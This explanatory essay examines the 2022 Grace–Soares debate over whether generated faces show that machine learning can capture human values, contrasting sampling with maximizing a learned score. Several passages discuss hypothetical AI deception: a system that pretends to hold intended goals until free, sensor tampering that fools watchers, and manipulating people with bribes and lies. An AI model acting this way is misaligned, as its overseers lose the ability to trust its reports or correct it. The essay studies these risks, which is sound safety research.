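# Sampled and maximized faces as an analogy for learning human values

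## Learned concepts and two ways of using them

The faces analogy in AI safety writing compares how a machine might learn from examples what a human face looks like with how it might learn what people value. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used it to argue that machine learning might capture human values well enough, since it already produces human faces with nothing important left out. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that the image a system rates as most face-like does not look human. Both claims can be true, because a trained system can be used to produce a face in more than one way. The dispute is over which way better models a powerful AI acting on values it has learned.

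### The fragility of value

Grace was responding to an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published in January 2009 as *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is the work of a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.)

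The best-known illustration imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks the human dislike of repetition. On Yudkowsky's account, it would spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. His reasoning rests on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. An agent that wants only the highest total of something should explore until further exploration no longer helps, then repeat the best thing it has found. Humans want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributed to a quirk of evolution that other minds need not share. The post also imagines a mind that pursues the feeling of discovery or love with nothing real behind it, and a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission of this kind would be fatal by itself, but not that every one would be.

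Each of these minds lacks a whole component of human value, but a mind could also have a component, such as boredom, and get it slightly wrong. Yudkowsky notes in a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, that nobody wants to get bored with breathing. People do want to get bored with one level of a video game, and MinibearRex (2013), in a summary of the post on the forum LessWrong, adds that changing the shade of the pixels should not turn it into a new game. A machine that had learned to avoid repetition, but with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as the same thing, might be content with endless recoloured copies of the same level.

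In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general lesson that readers tend to take from all this: extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal usually produces a worthless outcome. Carlsmith does not regard this claim as proven, and credits Grace with the observation that Yudkowsky's cases are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Even if the claim holds, bad outcomes do not follow automatically. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aim for those few. If value fragility is true, accuracy matters a great deal, so one needs to know how accurate a learned value is, and on which inputs.

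### How a network learns what a face is

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. The array's dimensions are usually height by width by three, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel (Lu, 2026, *Generative Models*). An image 1,024 pixels on a side therefore contains about 3.1 million numbers.

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another, using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set the parameters, a training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next example. Nobody writes down a definition of a face, so the network's learned concept of a face is whatever its parameters store that lets it recognise or produce faces.

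A classifier uses a learned concept for recognition. It takes an image and returns a score for each category, and the score for "face" is the image's face score. A generator takes a list of random numbers, called the latent, and returns a new image. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the aim as a model that can produce synthetic examples resembling the distribution of the training data. The discriminator is a classifier that helps train the generator by distinguishing real photographs from the generator's output.

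### How two kinds of generator make a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method that pairs a generator with a discriminator, now known as a generative adversarial network or GAN. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Draw some latents at random and run them through the generator. At first the results look nothing like faces.
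2. Show the discriminator these images along with real photographs, and adjust it so that its output moves toward 1 for the photographs and toward 0 for the generated images.
3. Draw fresh latents, and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output on its images rises.

For any fixed generator, the best discriminator gives an image x the value p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p(x) is the density of real photographs at x and g(x) is the density of generated images at x. If the generator matches the distribution of real photographs exactly, this value is 1/2 for every image, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

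A discriminator's output is therefore a poor stand-in for a face score. It measures how much more common an image is among photographs than in the generator's current output, so at the ideal end of training a flawless portrait gets 1/2, like every other image. The third step is itself a search for a higher score, and it produces faces because the second step keeps correcting that score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map many different latents to the same image, somewhat like Yudkowsky's mind replaying its one best experience.

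The most famous GAN for faces is StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) trained it for about a week on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. To make a face, the program draws 512 random numbers, and a network of eight layers converts them into a more convenient list of 512. A second network starts from a fixed grid of 4 by 4 points and enlarges it in stages to 1,024 by 1,024, using the list to control every stage. The coarse stages determine pose, face shape and glasses, the middle ones smaller facial features, and the fine ones mostly colour. Extra random noise determines where individual hairs and freckles go.

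In February 2019 the developer Phillip Wang put this network on a website, thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows a new face at every refresh. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* (2019) quoted Wang as saying that each face is made "from a 512-dimensional vector". Engadget's *Website uses AI to create infinite fake faces* (2019) called the results imperfect and pointed to a flaw below one woman's eyes.

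Most leading image generators now work by diffusion. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces the field's move from GANs to diffusion and its close relatives, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant paradigm for high-fidelity images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that showed it could produce high-quality images, faces among them. Their training program takes a photograph, picks a step number between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes in noise according to the formula

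noisy image = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network sees the noisy image and the step number, and its task is to predict the noise. To make a face, the program starts from pure noise and works backward through the 1,000 steps. At each one it subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise (except at the very end). An outline appears, then features, then detail.

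Ho and colleagues note that the network's prediction acts like a gradient of the data density, pointing toward images that are more common in the training data. So a diffusion model also does something like climbing. But it starts from a random place and noise keeps shifting it, and the whole procedure is designed to produce images of each kind about as often as they occur in the data, not to find the single most probable image.

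### Sampling and maximizing

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes the ideal generative model as one that trains on examples and then creates more from the same distribution. Sampling means drawing from the learned distribution, so each kind of image turns up about as often as it does in that distribution. Maximizing means searching all possible inputs for the one with the highest score. An invented case with only five possible images shows how much the two can differ.

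| Image | Frequency | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Snapshot, head slightly turned | 50% | 0.90 |
| B. Studio portrait, facing the camera | 30% | 0.95 |
| C. Face half behind a scarf | 15% | 0.70 |
| D. Blurry face in a crowd | 5% | 0.40 |
| E. Sheet of repeated eyes and mouths, no head | one in a million | 0.99 |

A sampler returns A about half the time and B, C or D nearly all the rest, while a maximizer always returns E. The classifier's 0.99 for E is a mistake, since a person would say that E is not a face at all. The mistake has almost no effect on the sampler, even if its concept of a face is no better, because it hardly ever draws E.

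Other procedures fall between sampling and maximizing. Drawing ten images and keeping the one with the highest score gives B about 97% of the time. B is a good face, and somewhat better than sampling usually gives. Drawing ten million and keeping the best almost certainly gives E. Optimization pressure is how far a search moves the result from what sampling would have given, and the base distribution is the distribution of ordinary examples that the search departs from. In this example, a little pressure improves the result, but a lot ruins it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks have anything like image E.

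People who want good-looking samples often avoid the extremes. Karras and colleagues observe that generators learn the sparse parts of the training distribution badly, which they call a significant open problem for all generative modelling. A common remedy, the truncation trick, pulls each latent toward the average but loses some variety. They used it for the sheet of sample faces in their paper, and when they pulled the latents all the way to the average, every one gave the same face. A published sheet of generated faces may therefore contain fewer unusual faces than plain sampling would produce.

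### Accurate where the examples are

A classifier can be right about A to D and so wrong about E because training corrects a network only on the examples it processes. At StyleGAN's resolution, an image consists of 3.1 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has about 7.6 million digits. The training set had 70,000 photographs. On images outside the examples it processes, the network's output is whatever its parameters happen to imply. In a proof, Goodfellow and colleagues likewise say that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" where neither real nor generated images fall.

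Suppose a classifier has learned to count eye-like patches and give a higher score the more it finds. This rule may never fail on ordinary portraits and pictures of empty rooms, because no photograph in the collection shows a person with forty eyes. Testing on photographs held back from training would not expose the error either, since they come from the same source. The error shows only when the classifier scores an image with forty eyes, which a search for the highest score is likely to produce because each extra eye raises the score.

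The score in that case is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Its failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Carlsmith makes the corresponding argument about values. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one across a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range. If the two goals no longer agree there, a top score on the wrong goal is no evidence of a high score on the right one, and one should expect the result to have about as much value as a random arrangement of matter.

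The argument's weak point is its "if", and Carlsmith says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. A network does not necessarily score strange inputs too high. A classifier that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would misjudge some unusual photographs of people but still be fairly safe to maximize. Maximizing is risky because it finds inputs that are scored too high wherever they exist, so good average accuracy does little to make it safe. Formal bounds on the damage depend on how far the search moves from the base distribution.

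A learned value would score outcomes, or plans for reaching them, much as a classifier scores images. An agent with such a value could sample plans of the kind that people holding the value typically choose. It could also search every plan open to it for the one with the highest score, as Yudkowsky's hypothetical paperclip maximizer does when it takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. An agent built around a generator could still search in this way. Goodfellow's tutorial describes a planner that uses a generative model to predict the results of different actions, then picks the actions predicted to lead to a desired state. The model supplies possible futures, and the agent searches among them. Would a powerful agent's use of a learned value be closer to sampling or to maximizing?

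## The argument from generated faces and the reply to it

The exchange over faces took place in 2022, in a blog post by Grace, a tweet by Soares and a long comment thread. Much of it repeats an older dispute in which the learned concept was a smile.

### A recogniser of happiness

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to give very intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's recent actions and unhappiness discourages them. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict security prices,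 and would value the happiness they predicted. A far more capable agent would thus act to raise a happiness score supplied by one learned concept.

Hibbard (2003), in the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an early objection by Yudkowsky. (SIAI was MIRI's name at the time.) Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that kept people euphoric would satisfy such a goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The plan would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the resulting fight. Hibbard replied that intelligence is, in essence, a simulation model of the world.

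In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smileys and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The chapter also included a much-repeated, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting tanks in photographs. The network learned to spot cloudy days instead, because the photographs with tanks had cloudy skies.

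Hibbard replied in 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smileys. *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard's response to the chapter, adds that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, for one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In Hibbard's view, reinforcement learning only separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them and does not specify an algorithm.

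Yudkowsky thought that a better algorithm would not help, and that even a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way as the tank detector if trained on the same photographs. In an exchange with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, he granted that a superintelligence would notice the difference between a smiley and a smiling person. But the smile of someone with a badly burned face also differs from ordinary smiles. The machine would recognize that both cases are unusual, but it could not determine from its examples which of them counts as happiness.

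Hibbard could be right about accuracy without answering this. A recogniser might beat people on every photograph of a real face and still give a molecular smiley a high score, since no training set contains one. Yudkowsky had no evidence that a good recogniser would score smileys highly. His tank story concerns a bad recogniser, which would have failed on new photographs taken on a sunny day. Both men were guessing about how a learned score behaves far from its training examples, and in 2006 neither had a system to test.

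### Grace's 2019 post and a proposed test

Grace's first post on the subject, *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), questioned the claim that any slightly wrong description of human values leads to a worthless future. In the usual examples, someone tries to write down what is good and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Grace expected a machine's learned concept of a face to have milder flaws, and guessed that the same would hold for values.

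Grace also questioned an assumption about how fast AI systems will gain influence. If they gain it gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with their influence. Companies and political processes are already somewhat out of line with human values, but law and social pressure keep pulling them back. Grace presented all this as a set of confusions and asked for corrections.

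The highest-rated reply came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objected that "distance" from human values has no agreed meaning. Two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in a network's representation, and many mathematically simple measures of distance do make value fragile. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems very good at learning suitable measures. Hand-written rules for recognizing images or speech would also be fragile, yet trained systems can do both.

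Wentworth accepted that networks would become very good at predicting images, but saw no way to verify that they group images as people do. With rich enough data, Wentworth expected a vision model to end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Values seemed different to Wentworth, partly because people disagree about them far more than about trees, and partly because a system can predict the world well without representing anyone's values. Shah conceded that if someone froze a system's learned values and then greatly increased its capabilities, the result was reasonably likely to be bad, but expected a real system to go on learning. Shah wanted to predict what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee and likened relying on prediction to designing the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones.

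Another commenter noted that adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to fool a network, prove that human and machine concepts can differ drastically in places. But an AI pursuing an imperfect idea of the good is not trying to fool anyone, so it might never come across such a place. To find out, the commenter suggested looking at the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" label and checking whether it would "actually look like a cat to us humans". If it does, then by analogy a machine's idea of the perfect utopia should be pretty good too. The commenter had also found a passage suggesting that it does not, because people who optimize an image to make a network's neurons fire tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns.

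The test suits an agent that maximizes, since a strong enough search can find a classifier's mistakes even if no one intends to fool it. The most cat-like image hardly matters for a sampler. A later review of the discussion generalized this point. It described value fragility as a measure of sensitivity, whose size can't be determined without specifying what uses the flawed values. A full maximizer and a milder optimizer could start from the same flawed representation and produce very different futures.

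### The argument of 2022

The 2022 post breaks the standard case for catastrophe into three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. If they are, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. If most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. Grace raises objections to each step, and faces come up in the objections to the one about bad goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

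1. The examples meant to show that value is fragile delete a whole component of human value, such as boredom.
2. Deleting a component shows little about what happens when every component is present and slightly off.
3. Systems that learn by imitating many examples make the slight kind of error. Faces are the evidence: removing the nose ruins a face, yet image generators do not leave out noses.
4. Advanced AI would get its values by training on examples, and not from a list that somebody wrote down.
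5. Its values would therefore probably be slightly off, which may be harmless.

Grace remarks, about the first two premises, that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero". Grace finds it odd to call this fragility, since faces would be fragile by that standard too.

For the third, the post cites thispersondoesnotexist.com, where almost none of the faces were "blatantly morphologically unusual in any way, let alone noseless". Grace had once seen a face made of neon green goo, and guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to. The post shows eight un-cherry-picked faces from the site. That is a small sample, since a generator that got three faces in ten wrong would still produce eight good ones in a row about 6% of the time. Grace's claim rests more on general familiarity with the site, and anyone could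 check it by refreshing the page.

The fourth premise explains why the older examples misled people. An adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as "a child drawing a face from memory" might leave out the nose. Grace guessed that in 2009 writing values down had seemed closer to the actual plan, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

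The last step is the weakest, because slightly wrong values might still be disastrous, though Grace could not think of a clear case. Would it be a catastrophe if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy? The endlessly recoloured game level perhaps comes closest to an example, but the result is terrible only if the AI pushes its idea of novelty to the limit.

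### How far apart are two sets of values?

Grace uses d for the distance between the goals people train an AI to have and the goals it ends up with, and argues that d need not be zero and may be very small.

The difference between an AI's values and human values need not be zero, because people's values also differ from one another, probably even after long reflection. Human values therefore fill a region, and even one person's reflection might end at different points in it, depending on accidents along the way. If an AI's values fall inside this region, a future under its control should be no worse in expectation than one under the control of some other human. A second, larger region around it contains values that incentives can keep in line, in the way that society gives most ill-meaning people reasons to behave. Grace thought this second region would be smaller for more capable creatures.

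People also learn many of their values from examples, so the differences among them may arise in a similar way to d and be similar in size. More training data shrinks d, but a finite set of examples always leaves some error. Training might also increase d by accidentally creating what the post calls a monster, a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others, which could be almost anything. A commenter on the 2019 post had raised the same worry, that once a system is deceiving its trainers, training no longer keeps its real objective close to the intended one. Setting this case aside, Grace thought that if AI learned someone's values as well as it learns faces, "it seems plausible that it carries them out better than I do".

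The post never says how to measure d. Ronny Fernandez, who found this the strongest part of the post, suggested a definition in a recorded conversation with the researcher Ege Erdil. Let U be a person's values and V an AI's. Find the best possible world according to U and the best possible world according to V, and judge both by U:

d = U(best world by U) − U(best world by V).

Erdil expected this number to be large even between the two of them, and Fernandez agreed. Grace had allowed that handing the future to another human might be a huge loss, and replied that people should then worry about something more general than AI. The reply is fair, but it makes the idea that human values fill a region much less reassuring. If people's ideal worlds are far apart by each other's standards, an AI's values could be as close to a person's as another human's are and still not be very close.

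The eight generated faces also do not show what Fernandez's definition measures, because they are ordinary draws and this d compares two maxima. In the invented example of five images, the classifier agrees well with human judgement on A to D but gives its highest score to the sheet of eyes and mouths. Its d is therefore enormous even though its average error is tiny.

Wentworth, replying to the review of the 2019 discussion, sketched a condition under which small errors stay cheap. Near the best world, one can approximate the true value of other worlds by

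value ≈ best value − ½ (k₁e₁² + k₂e₂² + ...),

where each e is how far the world has moved from the best one in some direction, and each k is how sharply value falls in that direction. A move of 0.1 costs 0.01 where k is 2, and 100 where k is 20,000. If the only changes open to an AI lie in directions with k near zero, its mistakes hardly matter, and if it can move in the steep directions, value is fragile. Wentworth warned that this toy model has a very long list of problems. An important one here is that the formula covers only worlds near the best one, whereas a maximizer with a flawed value may prefer a world nowhere near it.

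### Soares's reply

On Twitter, Fernandez asked several people at MIRI for their views. Soares replied with one line on each part of the post, and the line about goals was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When asked to explain, Soares interpreted Grace as saying that AIs can figure out what a face is, and accepted that. But Soares wrote that the "faciest possible thing" such a system could offer is "not very human!facelike", meaning not very face-like by human standards. Soares called this one of many objections, and also questioned whether anyone can aim an AI at a human concept in the first place.

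The reply needs two premises. The first is that the input that best fits a learned concept is not a good instance of the human concept. The second is that the AI systems that matter will look for the input that best fits. Images can be evidence only for the first premise. Soares asserted the second elsewhere in the same tweet, in answer to Grace's doubts about whether AI would be goal-directed: "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter".

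The structure of Grace's post gives Soares some support. The faces appear under the step about bad goals, where Grace already assumes that the systems are goal-directed. Grace also says that pursuing any one goal to the limit is the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals deadly, and it is fair to ask about the maximum for a system that does this. Grace has a better defence earlier in the post, in the argument that useful AI systems may pursue goals much more loosely, in which case the most face-like image matters little.

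Soares predicted in a tweet what an image would look like but did not include one. People in the thread offered conflicting guesses until one of them suggested running the experiment.

### What "most face-like" could mean

They also disagreed about which experiment it would be. In the five-image example, the most common image is the casual snapshot (A), the image with the highest face score is the sheet of eyes and mouths (E), and a person asked for the best face might well choose the studio portrait (B). Each is arguably the most face-like.

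A commenter, cfoster0, called Soares's phrase confused and wrote that machine learning researchers would take it to mean the face at the densest point in the generator's latents. The numbers in a latent come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the densest point is a list of zeros, which a later version of StyleGAN turns into a normal face. Soares probably meant the image that maximizes the score of a discriminator or classifier, but cfoster0 asked why that should matter when nobody uses these models that way.

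Another commenter thought it made more sense to look for the densest image in pixel space. The densest latent need not produce it, because a generator spreads some regions of latents over many different images and squeezes others into a few similar ones. For a generator that works in both directions, so that each image comes from exactly one latent, the rule is

density of image = density of latent ÷ stretching factor,

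where the stretching factor is the size of the determinant of the generator's derivatives at that latent. A latent less common than the list of zeros can therefore yield a denser image. StyleGAN does not work in both directions, so one would have to add up the contributions of all latents. The commenter suggested trying a normalizing flow, a kind of generator that engineers build to be reversible, and expected it to produce a normal face too.

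That expectation is less safe than it sounds, because the most likely single outcome can be quite atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, even though its chance of occurring is less than one in a billion trillion. Someone in the thread observed that the most likely essay under a language model is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. Looking for the latent or image with the highest probability density is also maximizing, but it maximizes density instead of a face score. A normal face at that point is reassuring about the generator, but it does not show what happens when someone maximizes a score for faces.

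The commenter who brought up essays defended the view that the most face-like image is the one with the highest score. Someone trying to write a really good essay wants the one that scores best on quality, whether or not it resembles the likeliest human essay. Likewise, an AI trying to make the world good needs a function that scores possible worlds so that it can choose among them. That function must stay reliable under heavy optimization pressure, which is much harder than being reliable on ordinary examples. A face generator only has to turn random numbers into realistic faces, and nobody searches for inputs that exploit its mistakes. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a score for worlds would stay reliable under that pressure.

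One commenter thought the discriminator was the natural choice for scoring faces, since its function is to determine whether something is a real face. The commenter predicted that the image it scored highest would be at least as weird as the output of DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates whatever a classifier detects in a picture. However, a classifier suits Soares's challenge better, because a discriminator's output is not really a face score.

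The same commenter made the more useful prediction that the faces will turn strange if the generator keeps training after the discriminator stops being updated. Some reinforcement learning systems have a similar structure, with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can find actions that exploit the critic's errors. The analogy suggests that a learned value may be safe to optimize only while someone keeps correcting it, which is close to Shah's point about freezing values.

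Several people still did not see the relevance. They argued that if a company trained a system to generate plans for increasing a factory's profits, the way others train GANs to generate faces, its errors should resemble a face generator's errors, and it would not matter that somebody could misuse the discriminator. Someone who wants a good essay could likewise sample from the distribution of good essays. The defender of the essay example answered that sampling works by staying close to typical examples, which lowers quality somewhat. The loss is small for faces because they are common in the training data. The defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered toward faces by a classifier, would produce poor or nightmarish ones. On this view, good futures are more like the missing faces, because most of them would seem strange to people today.

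Both sides accepted that an unrestrained search for a high classifier score gives bad images, and that staying near the base distribution prevents this. Their remaining disagreement was about whether an AI can do what people will want from it while staying near that distribution. A planner probably could if it only has to match good existing practice, but this is much less clear if it has to find a treatment or a technology unlike anything in its training data.

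The last reading of the phrase replaces the classifier with a person. One commenter noted that nobody knows what image would most strongly activate a particular person's face-detecting brain circuits, and expected it to look "pretty eldritch as well". Another thought cartoons, with their exaggerated features, might already be such images, and saw no reason why the images should look eldritch to the people they are made for. The image that most strongly activates those circuits could also differ from the one the person would, on reflection, choose as the best face. If so, people also have flawed face scores, but do not usually act by maximizing them.

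### Leaving nothing out and withstanding a search

Another commenter argued that Soares had answered a claim Grace never made, that a face classifier or discriminator would withstand an adversary. In the commenter's reading, Grace claimed that learned models of faces leave out nothing important, although people might once have expected them to. The commenter thought the record of machine learning supports this claim well, even though classifiers that withstand adversaries remain very hard to build. The commenter also doubted that alignment requires such classifiers.

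This is a correct reading of the passage about noses. A person listing human values will forget some that a network imitating millions of examples would mostly capture, which is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's particular illustrations. But Grace also drew a conclusion about how well an AI would carry out the values it had learned, and that depends on how the AI uses them.

A further gap is that a generator can learn features that a classifier misses. A generator trained on portraits draws noses because nearly every portrait has one. A classifier trained to tell portraits from pictures of furniture may rely on eyes and hair, and give a noseless face a high score because it was never penalised for doing so in training. An agent that picks plans by their score relies on the classifier's kind of knowledge. So the absence of noseless faces on a website does not settle even the narrower question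 of whether a learned score for values would leave out anything important.

### Judging faces and judging worlds

Fernandez and Erdil found a difference between faces and values that would matter even if no AI ever maximized anything. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture shows a human face, so they notice when a generator makes a mistake, and developers can correct it. People are much worse at judging whether a plan or a state of the world is good. Fernandez gave the example of an AI whose task is to keep a diamond in a room. In many situations, a human observer would think the AI had succeeded even though the diamond was gone.

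An AI that learns from human judgements may therefore learn what people take to be good instead of what is good. Erdil thought this could even be easier to learn, since simulating a human judge may be simpler than simulating the world. Such a system would pass every test that its trainers could set. Sampling does not prevent this problem, because a system that faithfully imitates plans that people rate highly also reproduces the raters' mistakes. Maximizing is worse, because it selects the plans that people overrate most.

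Fernandez proposed a cautious score that is high only when people are very confident that a world is good, and low when they think it bad, are unsure or disagree. To make the judging manageable, one could describe each world as the actual world with some change. Erdil objected that a change can be short to state but have consequences nobody foresees. For example, replacing the geometry of spacetime with ordinary Euclidean geometry would alter electromagnetism and chemistry. Fernandez answered that this world would get a low score because people would be unsure about it. Erdil replied that the AI could then propose worlds people would be sure about, and Fernandez added that people would be wrong about them.

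Fernandez concluded that the post had shifted the problem from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a trained system to report what it knows even where its human judges would believe something else. If people could evaluate worlds as well as they evaluate faces, Fernandez would have been fairly happy with a system that learned values as well as current systems learn faces. Erdil agreed that this would be pretty good but thought fragility still mattered, because even very rare errors could be disastrous in high-stakes uses.

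Erdil asked whether anyone would trust the model behind the faces enough to connect it to "an arbitrarily powerful optimizer". Fernandez replied that it could be trusted to draw a human face even if the world depended on it. Erdil answered that the model's developers had trained it for exactly that task. Fernandez had in mind one more sample from the model, whereas Erdil meant a search that uses what the model has learned about faces for some other purpose.

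One reply in the thread noted that people are not perfect at recognising faces. Its writer preferred to say that people agree far more about what a face is than about what a good world is, but was unsure whether the difference affected the argument. It probably does, because an image that everyone takes for a face is a face for most purposes, whereas everyone can agree that a plan is good and be mistaken about its consequences.

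Some readers of the 2019 post had gone further and doubted that people know their own values well enough to teach them. One called this ignorance of values and thought it a greater worry than fragility, especially in the unfamiliar situations the future will bring. Another asked what an AI that had learned from human behaviour would conclude about population ethics, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. Behaviour does not settle that question, so someone would have to tell the AI which human choices to treat as mistakes. Faces do not pose a comparable problem, because almost everyone can tell which photographs show a face without needing a theory.

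Grace's idea of a region of acceptable values gives a partial answer. Humans will make these mistakes too if they stay in charge, and an AI that shared their blind spots might do no worse. This argument works for an AI that considers roughly the plans humans would consider, but a much stronger search would find plans no human would have thought of that exploit the blind spots.

### Knowing a value and caring about it

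A different objection, made by one commenter, is that a superintelligent AI will of course understand human values, just as it will understand chemistry and engineering, but will not care about them. The same idea is the title of a 2013 post by Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On this view, nobody should have doubted that AI would learn what a face is long before it became dangerous, so the generated faces are no evidence of safety.

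Others disputed the history by quoting a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He described the difficulty of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no set of training examples fully fixes. If that was the problem, evidence that machines learn vague categories from examples is relevant. In the same essay, Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to produce winning moves. One commenter thought this fairly described how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from games against itself. A defender of the essay replied that such programs also use search. Someone then quoted DeepMind's finding that the network in its Go program AlphaGo, without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program.

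Part of the quarrel arose because "learn human values" can mean two things. An AI may come to understand human values as part of its general picture of the world, which gives it no reason to act on them. Or its designers may train a recogniser of what people value and install it as the AI's goal, as Hibbard proposed. The AI then pursues whatever the recogniser scores highly, and the remaining worry is whether the recogniser is right. Grace's d is likewise a distance between goals, and the case of the pretending monster already includes the possibility that training produces an AI that knows the intended goals but has others.

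The sceptics asked how anyone would use a classifier of happy scenes to make a separate AI pursue happiness. They also worried that an AI may still have a poor grasp of a concept like goodness early in its development, when people can shape its goals, and that people may have lost control of its training by the time it understands the concept well. One sceptic acknowledged that the AIs of 2022 were surprisingly good at vague human concepts, given how much else they could not do. This helps with the timing problem because it means that some of the understanding arrives early.

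In the discussion with Legg, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with other goals would study human approval in order to predict and manipulate people. It would naturally form a category of things humans approve of, including successful bribes and lies. It would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had time to reflect. What an AI knows about values may therefore depend on its goals. Yudkowsky also thought the step from an accurate model of actual human approval to a model of this idealized approval might be fairly short, so designers might be able to take it deliberately.

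The face generator cannot settle any of this, because it has no goals that could diverge from its knowledge. Training adjusts its images directly, and whatever it has learned about faces shows in them. It is evidence that a rich human concept can be learned from examples, and therefore that designers might have an accurate target for an AI. Soares's other objection would remain even if they succeeded in aiming the AI at that target. The AI could care about its learned concept of a good future exactly as its designers intended and still choose badly if the highest-scoring future resembled the sheet of eyes and mouths.

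## What accuracy on samples guarantees about a maximum

How much a maximizer loses by following a learned score depends on where the score is accurate. Accuracy on every possible input guarantees a limit on the loss, but accuracy on typical inputs guarantees no limit without further assumptions. Most of the theory is a search for assumptions that are both useful and plausible.

### Accuracy everywhere and accuracy on average

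Suppose the score of an input never differs from its true value by more than ε, whatever the input. Call the input with the highest true value "best" and the one with the highest score "chosen". Then

value(chosen) ≥ score(chosen) − ε ≥ score(best) − ε ≥ value(best) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the score, and the middle step holds because no input scores higher than the chosen one. A maximizer therefore loses at most 2ε, however powerful its search is. The distance d that Fernandez proposed is the same loss, so it also cannot exceed 2ε. Critics who rejected most of Grace's 2022 post conceded this bound. If ε is small compared with the gap between a good future and a terrible one, slightly wrong values are safe to maximize.

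The critics expected real errors to look different. They thought a score would be nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in some others. Their example was an AI that tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching, much as in Fernandez's case of the missing diamond.

A score can have a low average error and still lead a maximizer to a bad input. Suppose a score is exactly right on every input except one. That input is worth 1,000 points less than the best input, but its score is one point higher than the best input's, so the error is 1,001 points. If the input makes up a millionth of the base distribution, the average error is only about 0.001, but a maximizer picks this input and loses 1,000 points. Making the input rarer brings the average error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the loss. If the input never occurs in the base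 distribution, the average error is exactly zero.

Average accuracy is the right kind of accuracy for a sampler, because the average value of its outputs can fall short of their average score by at most the average error. The same reasoning covers milder forms of selection than maximizing. If a method makes no input more than k times as common as in the base distribution, its average error is at most k times the average error on that distribution. For sampling, k is 1, while for maximizing in the example just given, it is a million.

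### One bad item in a million

Erdil guessed that one or two of every million faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com would look very unrealistic. A bad face does no harm and helps developers fix the generator, so failures this rare matter only in the high-stakes uses that worried Erdil.

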